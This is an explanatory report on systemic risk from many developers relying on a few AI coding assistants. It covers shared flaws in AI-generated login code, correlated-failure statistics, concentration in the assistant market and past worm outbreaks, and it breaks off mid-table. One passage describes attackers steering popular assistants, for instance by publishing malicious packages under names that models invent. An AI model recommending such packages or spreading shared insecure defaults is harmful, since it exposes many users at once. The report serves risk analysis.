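# Systemic Risk from Many People Taking Technical Advice from a Few AI Assistants

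## How can many separate pieces of advice turn into one common failure?

Many people who write software or maintain computers now take technical advice from AI assistants, such as chatbots or coding agents that edit files on their own. They describe what they want in ordinary language, and the assistant replies with code, settings or repair steps. A trained language model produces these answers, and several assistants may run on the same model. A few companies supply the most capable models, so people who have never met can end up relying on the same one. Researchers have asked whether this creates a systemic risk, meaning a risk that many parties fail at once and cause more harm than separate failures would.

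Suppose several thousand unconnected small firms each ask an AI assistant to add a login page to their website, and each gets a page that works. If the pages handle passwords in nearly the same way, a weakness in one is probably present in most, and an attacker who learns how to break into one site can try the same method on the others.

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, tested a small version of this case. They gave the same plain request, for a web application with sign-up and login pages, to five setups: Google's Antigravity, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and GitHub Copilot with two different Claude models. All five programs used parameterized queries, which block a classic form of attack by keeping a visitor's text separate from database commands. None of the five locked an account after repeated wrong passwords, so an attacker could keep guessing.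 Only the program from Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 guarded against forged requests from other websites.

Leaving out the lockout was a default, meaning what a model does when the user hasn't specified otherwise. When the researchers added official US password guidelines to the request, four of the five setups included a lockout. Some of the similarity also came from the request, which specified the web framework and the database. The researchers compared a checklist of protections, not the text of the code. Assistants can also differ on more basic matters. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), Perplexity answered a request for a simple login page with code that stored passwords in plain text, while CodeWhisperer's code stored them hashed (scrambled).

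### A shared component and a shared source of decisions

Computer scientists use the term "monoculture" for a population in which most members depend on the same thing. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) applied the term to computers that run apparently identical software. The Air Force was then planning to give its desktop machines almost identical programs, and security experts worried that one attack would work on all of them.

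Advice creates a looser kind of dependence. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, distinguishes technological monoculture, in which many parties rely on one component, from algorithmic monoculture, in which they rely on one algorithm or decision rule. The recent disruptions at Amazon Web Services and CrowdStrike are examples of technological monoculture, while a shared lending model that misjudges the same applicants at every bank is an example of algorithmic monoculture. AI assistants may link the two, since many developers who rely on the same assistant for decisions can end up using the same libraries and settings.

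A flaw in a shared component is easier to repair than one spread by common advice, because the component's maker can publish one correction for everybody. Thousands of login pages that came from the same advice have no common maker, and probably nobody has a list of them. But the pages are not exact copies, so an attacker may have to adjust the method for each site, whereas identical software permits a reusable exploit, an attack that works on many separate systems with little or no change.

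The usual analogy is with farming, where a single pest can destroy a region that grows a single crop. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against accepting this analogy too quickly. They look mainly at hiring, where Kleinberg and Raghavan had earlier modelled the effects of a shared algorithm. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a single algorithm leaves as many people jobless as a variety of algorithms would, and changes only who they are. This argument does not apply to security, because the number of firms broken into each year is not fixed and could range from none to all.

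### The same average, a different worst year

If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a break-in during a year, the average is 10 break-ins a year. That average is the same whether the firms' weaknesses have separate causes or one shared cause, because averages add up in the same way however the events are linked. The link affects how far the number of break-ins in a particular year can stray from the average.

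Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori (2008), in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, give the formula for yes-or-no events that all have the same probability and the same correlation with each other. Let n be the number of firms, p the chance that any one of them fails, and r the correlation between any two. At r = 0, one firm's failure has no bearing on another's. At r = 1, all the firms fail together or none does. The variance of the number of failures is then

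np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

and its square root is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results spread around the average. The part in front of the square bracket is the variance for unconnected firms. The part with r comes from pairs of firms, and 1,000 firms make 499,500 pairs, so even a weak link between any two of them adds up.

| Correlation between firms (r) | Average failures | Standard deviation |
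|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 32 |
| 1 | 10 | about 99 |

At r = 0, the number of break-ins is close to average in almost every year, and the chance of more than 20 in a year is less than two in a thousand. At r = 1, no firms are broken into in 99 years out of 100, on average, and all 1,000 are broken into in the remaining year. Someone who watched the r = 1 group for ten years would most likely see no break-ins and might well judge it the safer group.

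For the values in between, the formula gives the size of the spread but not its shape. An r of 0.1 could mean that about 109 firms fail in one year out of eleven and none fail in the others. It could also mean that about nine firms fail in an ordinary year and all 1,000 fail about once in a thousand years. Both patterns average 10 failures a year with a standard deviation of 32, but they require very different preparations.

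A larger population does not remove the problem. With a million firms and r = 0, the standard deviation is about 0.01% of the population. At r = 0.1, it stays near 3% however many firms join. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) predicts that correlated risk among AI trading agents will also persist as their number grows. However, its experiments used simulated markets, and the effect of population size was left for later tests.

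The comparison so far keeps p at 1% on both sides, which is a large assumption because good advice should lower p. Schneider's report concluded that one configuration built by experts would contain fewer mistakes than many separate ones, because the experts could put more care into it. If shared advice halved each firm's risk to 0.5% but brought r to 0.1, the average would drop from 10 break-ins to 5, while the standard deviation would rise from 3 to about 22. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse one year with 100 break-ins is than ten years with 10 each.

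Failures probably do more harm when they happen together than when they are spread out. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* models networks in which many machines have the same vulnerable software, and finds that simultaneous failures lead to longer repair times and a greater loss of service. Repair staff who could handle ten incidents spread over a year would face a queue if all ten happened at once. Here, a risk is systemic if failures could happen together and do more harm as a result. Other writers use the word more broadly. The *International AI safety report 2026*, as summarised by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, counts risks to the labour market as systemic.

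r is hard to measure. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if each had its own cause, so researchers must first decide how often separately caused failures would coincide. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that findings of excessive agreement between models depend on this baseline, and also on which models and questions the researchers include. If a question is hard, many models will get it wrong without any special link between them. Comparisons with life before AI have the same difficulty. r was not zero before AI either, because programmers who copied the same popular answer from a website also had correlated flaws.

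### Five conditions for a common failure

For advice to cause a common failure, five conditions have to hold together:

1. Many people ask few models.
2. The models answer alike.
3. Users keep the answer.
4. The answer contains a flaw that matters.
5. Something triggers the flaw widely before people repair it.

Each condition can shrink the damage. In an invented example, 600 of the 1,000 firms use assistants that run on one model, 480 of these receive the same flawed login page, and half of those, 240, put it online unchanged. If attackers can reach only a quarter of the 240 before the owners fix them, the vulnerable population (the systems that have the flaw and that an attacker can reach) is 60. A large market share therefore does not by itself lead to a large common failure.

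Usage figures are relevant to the first condition, though they measure how often people ask and not what they do afterwards. The second is fairly easy to test, since a researcher can send the same request to many models, and the result matters a lot. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes the failure of a single widely adopted model from failures that several models share. Suppose that four equally popular models serve the 1,000 firms, and that all the firms on a given model fail together. If the four models' faults are unrelated, the standard deviation drops from 99 to about 50. If the models have the same faults, having several suppliers doesn't lower it at all.

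Evidence on the third condition has to come from finished work. Burtch points out that people phrase their requests differently and edit what they receive, so similar answers need not lead to similar programs. In his study of entries to Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, code became more alike in wording, but approaches did not clearly converge. A flaw in a login page could lie in the wording of the code or in the approach, and a user who cares only that the page works may never check for one.

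Direct evidence on the fourth condition shows that flaws repeat. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,050 programs from six models and found that programs with the same visible feature, such as a file upload, tended to have the same hidden weaknesses. The study counted alerts from automatic scanners, not successful break-ins. This weakens the evidence somewhat, because Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) reports that most of the serious scanner alerts its researcher checked by hand were false. Invicti sells security scanners, so it has an interest in the subject, but it also found newer models' code much better than it had expected.

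Its most striking result was that 1,182 of the 20,656 applications the company generated with various models contained the same secret key, which should be unique to each application. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) offers a likely reason. Models tend to deliver a complete program that runs immediately, so they write an actual value where a human answer would leave a blank for the reader to fill in. In one of the paper's comparisons, the same models also added a login safeguard that the human answers had left out.

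None of these studies tests the fifth condition. Invicti made its applications for research and they had no users, so they faced no real-world attacks. The closest recorded examples of a wide trigger acting on a shared flaw are past outbreaks of computer worms, which are programs that spread themselves from machine to machine. Those outbreaks involved shared software rather than shared advice.

### Three ways to fail together

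The login pages are an example of the first way, in which people build the same flaw into separate systems. This can happen slowly and without anyone noticing. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which concerns British finance, observes that a firm cannot see a shared dependency from its own position or remove it with its own controls. Testing a single answer does not help much either. Burtch argues that a suggestion can be acceptable for each person who receives it and still create a risk once very many people adopt it. Correcting the model also does not fix the pages that customers have already built.

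An attacker could also target the source of the advice. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) treats coding assistants as part of the software supply chain, the series of tools and suppliers through which a program reaches its users. Someone who can influence what a popular assistant recommends does not need to find a flaw in each firm's website, because the firms will install the harmful item themselves. For example, if a model recommends a software package that does not exist, an attacker can publish something harmful under that name. The number of people who receive the same recommendation matters even if each model has different habits, because the attacker chooses which model to target.

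Many people can fail at once even when the advice has no flaw, because the service they all use can stop or change. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the ways one provider can affect all its customers: an outage, a price rise, a new rule on acceptable use, or the retirement of a model. Unlike a hidden flaw, an outage is obvious within minutes, and in most cases the harm stops growing when the service returns. A firm can prepare by keeping a substitute model from a different provider, though it will lose some quality and need a separate security and legal review. The substitute would keep the firm's programmers working during an outage, but it would not fix a flaw in a login page that is already online.

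## How concentrated is technical advice today?

Nearly all professional programmers now use AI assistance. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, of more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed worldwide, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily. The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to *A look back before we look forward* (2026) from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that surveys developers every year.

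Developers mostly use AI for help with writing code. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they already knew, and 61% used it for debugging. Only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, which customers depend on. A shared flaw is therefore more likely to reach a live system in new code than through a repair command typed during an emergency.

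Ordinary users are harder to count, because most surveys ask about chatbots in general rather than technical advice. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots and that 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. DSIT, the British government's technology department, found that 59% of UK adults had used generative AI in the previous three months. The EU figure for 2025 was a third (Eurostat, *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals*, 2026).

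Most of this use has nothing to do with computers. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in an analysis described in the newsletter Forklightning. But OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of ChatGPT users above 1 billion, so even a few per cent of their messages is a lot of technical advice. OpenAI's published usage data probably understate the amount, because they exclude company accounts and the firm's coding agent, Codex, according to its *Signals individual data* (2026). Claude's users are more technical. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that about a sixth of conversations in the company's chat and office products yield code or other technical work, a figure that excludes its coding agent, Claude Code.

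### Why the surveys disagree

In three surveys from 2026, GitHub Copilot's share was 21% (JetBrains), 59% (Stack Overflow) and 83% (commissioned by the security company Black Duck). The figures differ partly because the surveys counted different things. JetBrains counted individual developers who use Copilot at work. Black Duck's figure, reported in *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind* (Mascellino, 2026), is a share of teams, and a team may count even if only one member uses it.

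The samples differ too. Black Duck's survey had 831 respondents. Stack Overflow's had about 31,000, but they chose to take part, and according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), the company finds them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Stack Overflow also changed its question about AI in 2026, so comparisons with earlier years are unreliable. JetBrains set quotas by region and reweighted its answers, including for familiarity with its own products, so its figures are probably the best of the three for comparing assistants.

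All three companies also have relevant commercial interests. JetBrains sells an assistant that competes with the ones it ranks, Black Duck sells security testing, and Stack Overflow licenses its archive of answers to AI developers. These interests are a reason to put little weight on a difference of a few points and to trust a finding more when it recurs across surveys, though they don't show that the numbers are wrong. One recurring finding is that most developers who use AI use one of a few products.

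### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. Squaring makes large suppliers count for much more than small ones. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

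JetBrains' percentages add up to 110 because some developers use several assistants. The table shows each percentage divided by 1.1, so that the shares add up to 100.

| Assistant | Developers using it at work | Share of reported use | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 39% | 35.5% | 1,257 |
| GitHub Copilot | 21% | 19.1% | 364 |
| Codex | 16% | 14.5% | 212 |
| Cursor | 12% | 10.9% | 119 |
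| JetBrains AI | 9% | 8.2% | 67 |
| OpenCode | 7% | 6.4% | 40 |
| Google Antigravity | 6% | 5.5% | 30 |
| Total | 110% | 100% | 2,089 |

An index of 2,089 corresponds to a market of about 4.8 equal suppliers (10,000 divided by 2,089). The calculation gives the same weight to an assistant that someone opens once a week as to one that runs all day, and it omits products too small for JetBrains to list.

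Regulators use the index to judge whether a merger would weaken competition, but it also fits the problem of common failures. Take again the 1,000 firms with a 1% risk each, and suppose as before that each supplier's firms all fail together, independently of the other suppliers' firms. A supplier with a share s of the firms adds (1,000s)² × 0.01 × 0.99 to the variance. Adding up all the suppliers gives a standard deviation of

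1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99 × H)

where H is the index divided by 10,000. With JetBrains' shares the result is about 45, compared with 99 for a single supplier.

### Assistants, models and makers

That calculation counts each assistant as a separate source, which is often wrong. In the login-page test by Singh and colleagues, two of the five setups were Copilot running on Claude models, so a Copilot customer may get advice from the same model as a Claude Code customer. Cursor, JetBrains AI and OpenCode also let users choose between models from different makers. These three and Copilot account for 49 of the 110 points in the table.

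JetBrains' figures cover products, not the models behind them, so counting users by model maker requires an assumption. The users of these four products might divide evenly between models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google or, at the extreme, all choose Claude. In both cases, Claude Code's users count for Anthropic, Codex's for OpenAI and Antigravity's for Google.

| What is counted | Assumption | Index | Standard deviation |
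|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants | Each of the seven is a separate source | about 2,090 | about 45 |
| Makers | The four products' users divide evenly | about 3,810 | about 61 |
| Makers | The four products' users all choose Claude | about 6,640 | about 81 |
| Models | As in the even division, with two models per maker | about 1,920 | about 44 |

Stack Overflow's respondents used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models about equally and Google's much less, which suggests an index between the two rows for makers. The index can't fall below 3,333 with only three makers. Models from other makers, including the freely downloadable ones that OpenCode can run, would lower it somewhat.

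The last row accounts for makers that offer several models. Anthropic reports that 54% of Claude Code sessions run on Opus, its line of larger models. If every maker's use were split 54 to 46 between two models, the index would be about half as high. The lower index is reassuring only if two models from the same maker make different mistakes, which market shares don't measure.

Whether to count models, products or makers depends on what goes wrong. A flaw that a model acquires in training affects everyone who uses that model, whichever product they use. If attackers tamper with an editor plug-in, only its users are at risk, even if other products run on the same model. An outage at one model maker could stop several assistants at once.

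Estimates for ordinary users depend even more on the choice of measure. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of US adults ever use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, and less than 10% each Grok, Claude and Character.ai. The same calculation gives an index of about 2,310. But IAB UK's *AI Usage Statistics* (2026) reports that ChatGPT took 76% of the time people in the UK spent on AI tools in January 2026, which alone puts the index above 5,700. That figure is probably too high, because the measurement left out AI built into search engines and may have missed some phone apps. Turner (2026) reports a YouGov ranking in which only 30% of UK users preferred ChatGPT. Time spent is probably the closest of these measures to the amount of advice people receive, although none of them separates technical questions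 from other questions.

### Leaders change quickly

In JetBrains' surveys, Claude Code's share rose from 18% in January 2026 to 39% by the summer, and Codex's rose from 3% to 16%. Copilot's share fell from 29% to 21% in a year. Visual Studio Magazine's *Stack Overflow Dev Survey* (2025) reported that ChatGPT, with 82%, and Copilot, with 68%, led the agent tools in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey. A year later Claude Code was ahead of Copilot, though the categories may not match exactly.

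Because of this turnover, the software already in use was written with a wider mix of assistants than today's market shares suggest. A company's website may contain code from Copilot in 2024, Cursor in 2025 and Claude Code in 2026. But a very large number of people can also move to the same new assistant within six months, before anyone has had much time to study the advice it tends to give.

Developers also consult more than one source. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) found that only 1% of respondents relied on AI alone, while 58% used it alongside technical documentation and 50% alongside Stack Overflow. This is good evidence that programmers don't generally accept whatever a single model proposes, though it would be stronger if it showed that they check the same answer in two places. Someone who uses Claude for one project and documentation for another still relies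 on a single source each time.

The sources are not fully independent either. Stack Overflow complains that chatbots and search summaries draw on its users' answers without always giving credit. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, six in ten US adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. A developer who checks a chatbot's answer with a web search may get a second model's answer based on the same old post as the first.

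### What programmers relied on before

Shared advice caused shared flaws well before chatbots. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) collected security-related code snippets from Stack Overflow and trained a classifier to identify the insecure ones. They found snippets from the collection in 15.4% of the 1.3 million Android applications they searched, and 97.9% of those applications contained at least one insecure snippet. That is roughly 196,000 applications with insecure code that their programmers could have copied from the site.

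The study detected copied code but did not test whether anyone had attacked it. It is still direct evidence that users keep the answers they find, along with any flaws in them. Nearly everyone used the same site, and most reached it through the same search engine.

Measured by the number of suppliers, technical advice may be less concentrated now than it was ten years ago. But a website with many authors is not a single source in the way a model is. Stack Overflow's answers came from many people who had different habits and often disagreed on the page. Readers probably copied the top answer far more often than the fifth, which limited the variety in practice, though they could still see that other answers existed.

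That public store of answers has been shrinking. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where people had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. In the 2026 survey, 64% said they visited Stack Overflow less for simple questions, while 16% visited more to check the sources of AI answers. Search has held up better, with 83% still looking for answers online, compared with 70% who ask AI.

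### Private answers and agents that act

On a public site, a reader who spots a security hole in an answer can comment, vote the answer down or edit it, and the next reader sees the warning. A chatbot gives its answers privately, so if a thousand people receive the same bad advice, a correction from one of them usually doesn't help the others. This privacy also makes it harder for researchers to trace flaws, which Fischer and colleagues could do only because the original answers were public.

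Public correction also had limits. A comment on a web page did not fix applications that already contained the code, and a popular insecure answer could stay up for years. A model's maker can change the advice for all future users with one update, if it learns of the problem. Thousands of readers could once repair a bad answer, but now mainly the maker can. It is unclear which arrangement corrects mistakes faster overall.

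Coding agents can also carry out technical advice, by editing files and installing packages themselves. Someone who copied code from a website had to paste it into a file and install any packages it needed, and could have second thoughts along the way.

Anthropic rates, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much users leave to Claude's judgment. Sessions in Claude Code score 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in its chat and office products, and 0.53 points higher when the result is a script or a piece of code. About two-thirds of the average gap arises because people delegate more on the same tasks, and the rest because they bring different tasks. The gap is smaller but remains when the products use the same model. Apps and websites are among the outputs where users delegate most, because building one involves many choices that users don't specify and that the model's defaults settle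 instead.

Most developers do not trust agents blindly. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. But Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that the share who strongly agreed that security concerns were a barrier to using agents fell from 56% in 2025 to 44% in May 2026. Some flaws are also much easier to check for than others. A developer who simply tries a page will not notice a missing lockout like the one on the login pages.

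## What did worm outbreaks show about computers that share a flaw?

A computer worm spreads without help from a user. Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, contrasts it with a virus, which attaches itself to another program and does nothing until that program runs. A single attacker can therefore use a worm to reach a large share of the machines with the same flaw within hours or even minutes. Researchers measured several outbreaks closely, so worms provide some of the best data on what happens when a shared flaw is triggered across many machines.

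### How fast a worm spreads

Many early worms sent the same attack to one random internet address after another. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described their growth with one equation. Let i be the fraction of the vulnerable population that the worm has infected, and let K be the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds and infects per unit of time at the start. Then

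di/dt = Ki(1 − i)

Early on, almost every vulnerable machine the worm finds is uninfected, so the factor (1 − i) is close to 1 and the number of infections doubles every 0.69/K. Later, most of the vulnerable machines it finds are already infected, so growth slows and the curve flattens into an S shape.

K is the number of addresses an infected machine tries per second, multiplied by the chance that a random address belongs to a vulnerable machine. The internet then had about 4.3 billion possible addresses. The equation assumes that nobody repairs or disconnects a machine during the outbreak, that all infected machines search equally fast, and that every machine can reach every other. None of these assumptions is quite true, but the curve fitted the early hours of real outbreaks well.

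The worm called Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues, in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, counted about 75,000 infected machines and estimated that the number doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The search speed follows in three steps:

1. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds means that K is 0.69/8.5, or about 0.082 per second. Each infected machine found a new victim roughly every 12 seconds.
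2. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, about one random address in 57,000 was vulnerable.
3. To find 0.082 victims per second, a machine had to try 0.082 × 57,000 addresses, or about 4,700 per second.

The measured average was about 4,000 addresses per second. The two figures would match if about 88,000 machines had been vulnerable. That is plausible, because a fault in the worm's random-number generator hid some infected machines from the researchers' monitors. But the agreement is looser than it looks, because the same analysis also gives K as 7 per minute. By the equation, that means a doubling time of 5.9 seconds and a search speed of about 6,700 addresses per second.

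The equation also gives the effect of a smaller vulnerable population. In this table, Slammer's search speed stays at 4,700 and the outbreak starts from one infected machine.

| Vulnerable machines | Doubling time | Time to infect 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 8.5 seconds | about 3 minutes |
| 37,500 | 17 seconds | about 5 minutes |
| 7,500 | 85 seconds | about 23 minutes |
| 750 | 14 minutes | about 3 hours |

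Halving the number of vulnerable computers halves the number of victims, but it only doubles the time a worm's infections take to double. Five minutes is still too little time for administrators who can't respond in three, and even a tenth as many vulnerable computers would leave them less than half an hour.

In reality Slammer took longer than three minutes because its own traffic slowed it down, though it still infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten. After about three minutes, the infected machines together were trying 55 million addresses per second, or only about 730 each, because their network connections were full.

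### From Morris to Witty

The Morris worm appeared on 2 November 1988, when the internet connected about 60,000 computers. It used flaws in two common Unix programs, guessed passwords, and exploited a feature that let users move between trusted machines without a password. According to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by auditors for the US Congress, the worm reportedly infected up to 6,000 computers. That figure has a weak basis, because someone at MIT estimated that a tenth of the university's machines had the worm, and journalists applied the same proportion to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 computers were infected.

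About three-quarters of the computers on the internet ran some version of Unix, but the worm infected only two makes, VAX and Sun-3, because its main program was compiled for those and could not run on others. So even the higher estimate of infections is only about 13% of the Unix machines.

The Code Red worm attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. Its first version barely spread because every copy used the same starting value for its random numbers and so tried the same list of addresses. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) reports that a corrected version, with nearly the same code and exploiting the same flaw, infected 359,104 machines in under 14 hours. The vulnerable population was the same for both versions, so the difference in spread came from the change to the worm.

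Moore and Shannon judged that the Code Red worm did little damage to the machines it infected. It tried to flood the White House website with traffic, but it targeted a fixed numerical address, so the attack was easy to avoid. Cleaning up was still expensive. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, cite an estimate of more than $2.6 billion for Code Red and its later strains. They also found that most victims were home and small-business users.

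Code Red infected almost five times as many machines as Slammer but spread far more slowly. Staniford and colleagues put its K at 1.8 per hour, which implies that each infected machine tried about six addresses per second. Code Red had to open a connection and wait for a reply before it could attack. Slammer fitted into a single small packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. This difference affected speed much more than the number of vulnerable machines did.

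Slammer's traffic shut out legitimate users, even though the worm contained no destructive code. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash-machine network, and the loss of data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Many networks blocked the worm's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but prevented almost no infections, because nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected.

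In March 2004, the Witty worm attacked niche firewall and intrusion-detection software from one company, Internet Security Systems. Shannon and Moore (2004) estimate in *The Spread of the Witty Worm* that at most 12,000 machines were vulnerable and that the worm had reached most of them after about 45 minutes. It overwrote random parts of each infected machine's hard drive until the machine crashed. *Witty once more* (Mikko, 2004), a note from the security company F-Secure, suggests that 12,000 is too low because some machines crashed almost at once and others were hidden behind firewalls.

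The growth equation also works well for Witty. An infected machine tried about 970 addresses per second at the peak, and one random address in 358,000 was vulnerable, so the number of infections should have doubled about every 4.3 minutes. Starting from a single machine, the worm would have needed about 70 minutes to reach 90% of its targets. But 110 machines were infected in the first ten seconds. Starting from 110, the equation gives 42 minutes, close to what Shannon and Moore observed.

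They concluded that the attacker had started with a list of targets or with machines already under control. Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) disputes the target-list explanation, noting that most of the earliest victims had addresses belonging to an Army base in Arizona. Whatever the explanation, the head start saved the worm almost half an hour.

### Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya

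Conficker, first detected in November 2008, was much larger. Estimates from January 2009 range from almost 9 million to 15 million infected Windows computers, in government offices and hospitals as well as homes. Infections were hard to count because Conficker's methods changed from version to version. The first version used a flaw in Windows. A later one also guessed administrators' passwords and spread on USB drives, so repairing the flaw no longer gave full protection. Conficker grounded some French naval aircraft because their crews could not download flight plans, but it did little damage for its size.

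WannaCry did more harm while infecting far fewer machines. In May 2017 it encrypted files on Windows computers and demanded payment to release them. Digital Health News' *NHS could have fended off Wannacry disruption says NAO report* (2017) reports that it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 34% of the trusts that run National Health Service hospitals and other services. HFMA's *Cyber attack hit more than a third of trusts* reports that it also infected computers at 595 family doctors' practices, and that the health service estimated about 19,000 appointments were cancelled. Five emergency departments had to send some patients elsewhere.

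NotPetya followed in June 2017. It first reached many of its victims through a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread inside company networks using stolen passwords and the same Windows flaw as WannaCry. The passwords let it into machines whose owners had already patched the flaw. The damage totaled about $10 billion by a White House estimate, mostly because the worm made files unrecoverable at large firms with offices in Ukraine. Those firms shared a supplier and a habit of reusing administrator passwords as much as they shared a flaw.

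### A common failure without an attacker

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which companies use to detect attacks on their computers. The Windows machines that received it crashed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). But machines that had already crashed could not download a fix, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

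CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a small mismatch. The update required the software to compare 21 values, but the software supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing value crashed Windows. The mismatch had existed since February. Tests missed it because the test files accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never had to read that value. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked for the same reason.

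Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributes the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's use by large organisations that run critical services. Microsoft had an interest in reporting a small percentage, since the public saw Windows screens fail, but its explanation fits the evidence from hospitals.

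Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning hospital networks from outside to detect ransomware attacks when the CrowdStrike update went out. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%) right after the update. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 were directly relevant to patients, including access to health records and fetal monitoring systems. Most recovered within six hours. The researchers did not confirm the cause with each hospital, so some of the 759 may have had other problems that day. Probably few did, because outages of the connections that hospitals use to share records rose from an average of 6 a day in the previous two weeks to 128 that day.

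CrowdStrike's update reached machines faster than any worm in this history because a supplier already has a connection to each customer, while a worm has to search for machines to infect. Slammer infected about 75,000 machines in ten minutes, and the update crashed more than 100 times as many in little over an hour. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and lets customers decide when to install them.

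### A small population can be enough

These cases give mixed evidence on market dominance. Staniford and colleagues expected attackers to concentrate on software that was both very common and very uniform, because a worm targeting such software finds victims faster and infects more machines. Code Red, Conficker and WannaCry fit that prediction. In 2003 a group of security experts argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a threat to security.

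Witty and Slammer show that an attacker does not need a dominant product. Moore and colleagues noted that people had considered populations of fewer than about 20,000 vulnerable machines fairly safe from worms that search for targets at random. They calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour. A year later, Witty infected about 12,000 in roughly an hour.

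But a product's popularity still affected how fast a worm spread. eWeek quotes Nicholas Weaver, who helped to analyse both worms, as saying that Witty could have spread as fast as Slammer on a more widely used product. By the growth equation, Witty would have needed about 360,000 vulnerable machines to do so, roughly the number that Code Red infected.

An AI assistant's low market share is therefore weak protection. An assistant used by 2% of developers could still produce more programs with the same flaw than there were targets for the Witty worm. The damage also depends on whose machines fail, which market share doesn't measure. Conficker infected at least 40 times as many computers as WannaCry, yet WannaCry disrupted more hospitals. A flaw in the advice given to a few hundred hospital administrators could do more damage than a flaw in thousands of hobby projects.

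### Most worms left most machines alone

These outbreaks usually affected only some of the product's users. Code Red infected only web servers that lacked the latest patch. Almost two-thirds of English health trusts escaped disruption from WannaCry, although trusts throughout the health service used Windows. The CrowdStrike update did not affect the company's Mac and Linux customers, and it reached only Windows machines that ran a recent version of Falcon and were online during the 78 minutes it was available.

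Small technical differences kept some machines that had the flaw from spreading a worm. Staniford and colleagues describe a later worm, Code Red II, that used the same flaw as Code Red. Its attack worked on Windows 2000 but only crashed machines running the older Windows NT, so their owners lost service for a while but the worm could not use those machines to spread.

The Witty worm is the main exception. SDSC (2004), the San Diego computing centre whose analysts studied it, reported that the worm infected nearly all the computers running the vulnerable products. The owners had taken more care than most people by buying security software, but they had only a day to update it.

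In most of these outbreaks, the share of users who escaped infection depended largely on how many had fixed the flaw by the time the worm appeared.

### Repairs existed but had not reached everyone

The table compares the number of machines affected with the time that owners had to install a correction.

| Outbreak | Machines affected | Time between correction and outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | 1,000 to 6,000 | None for most sites |
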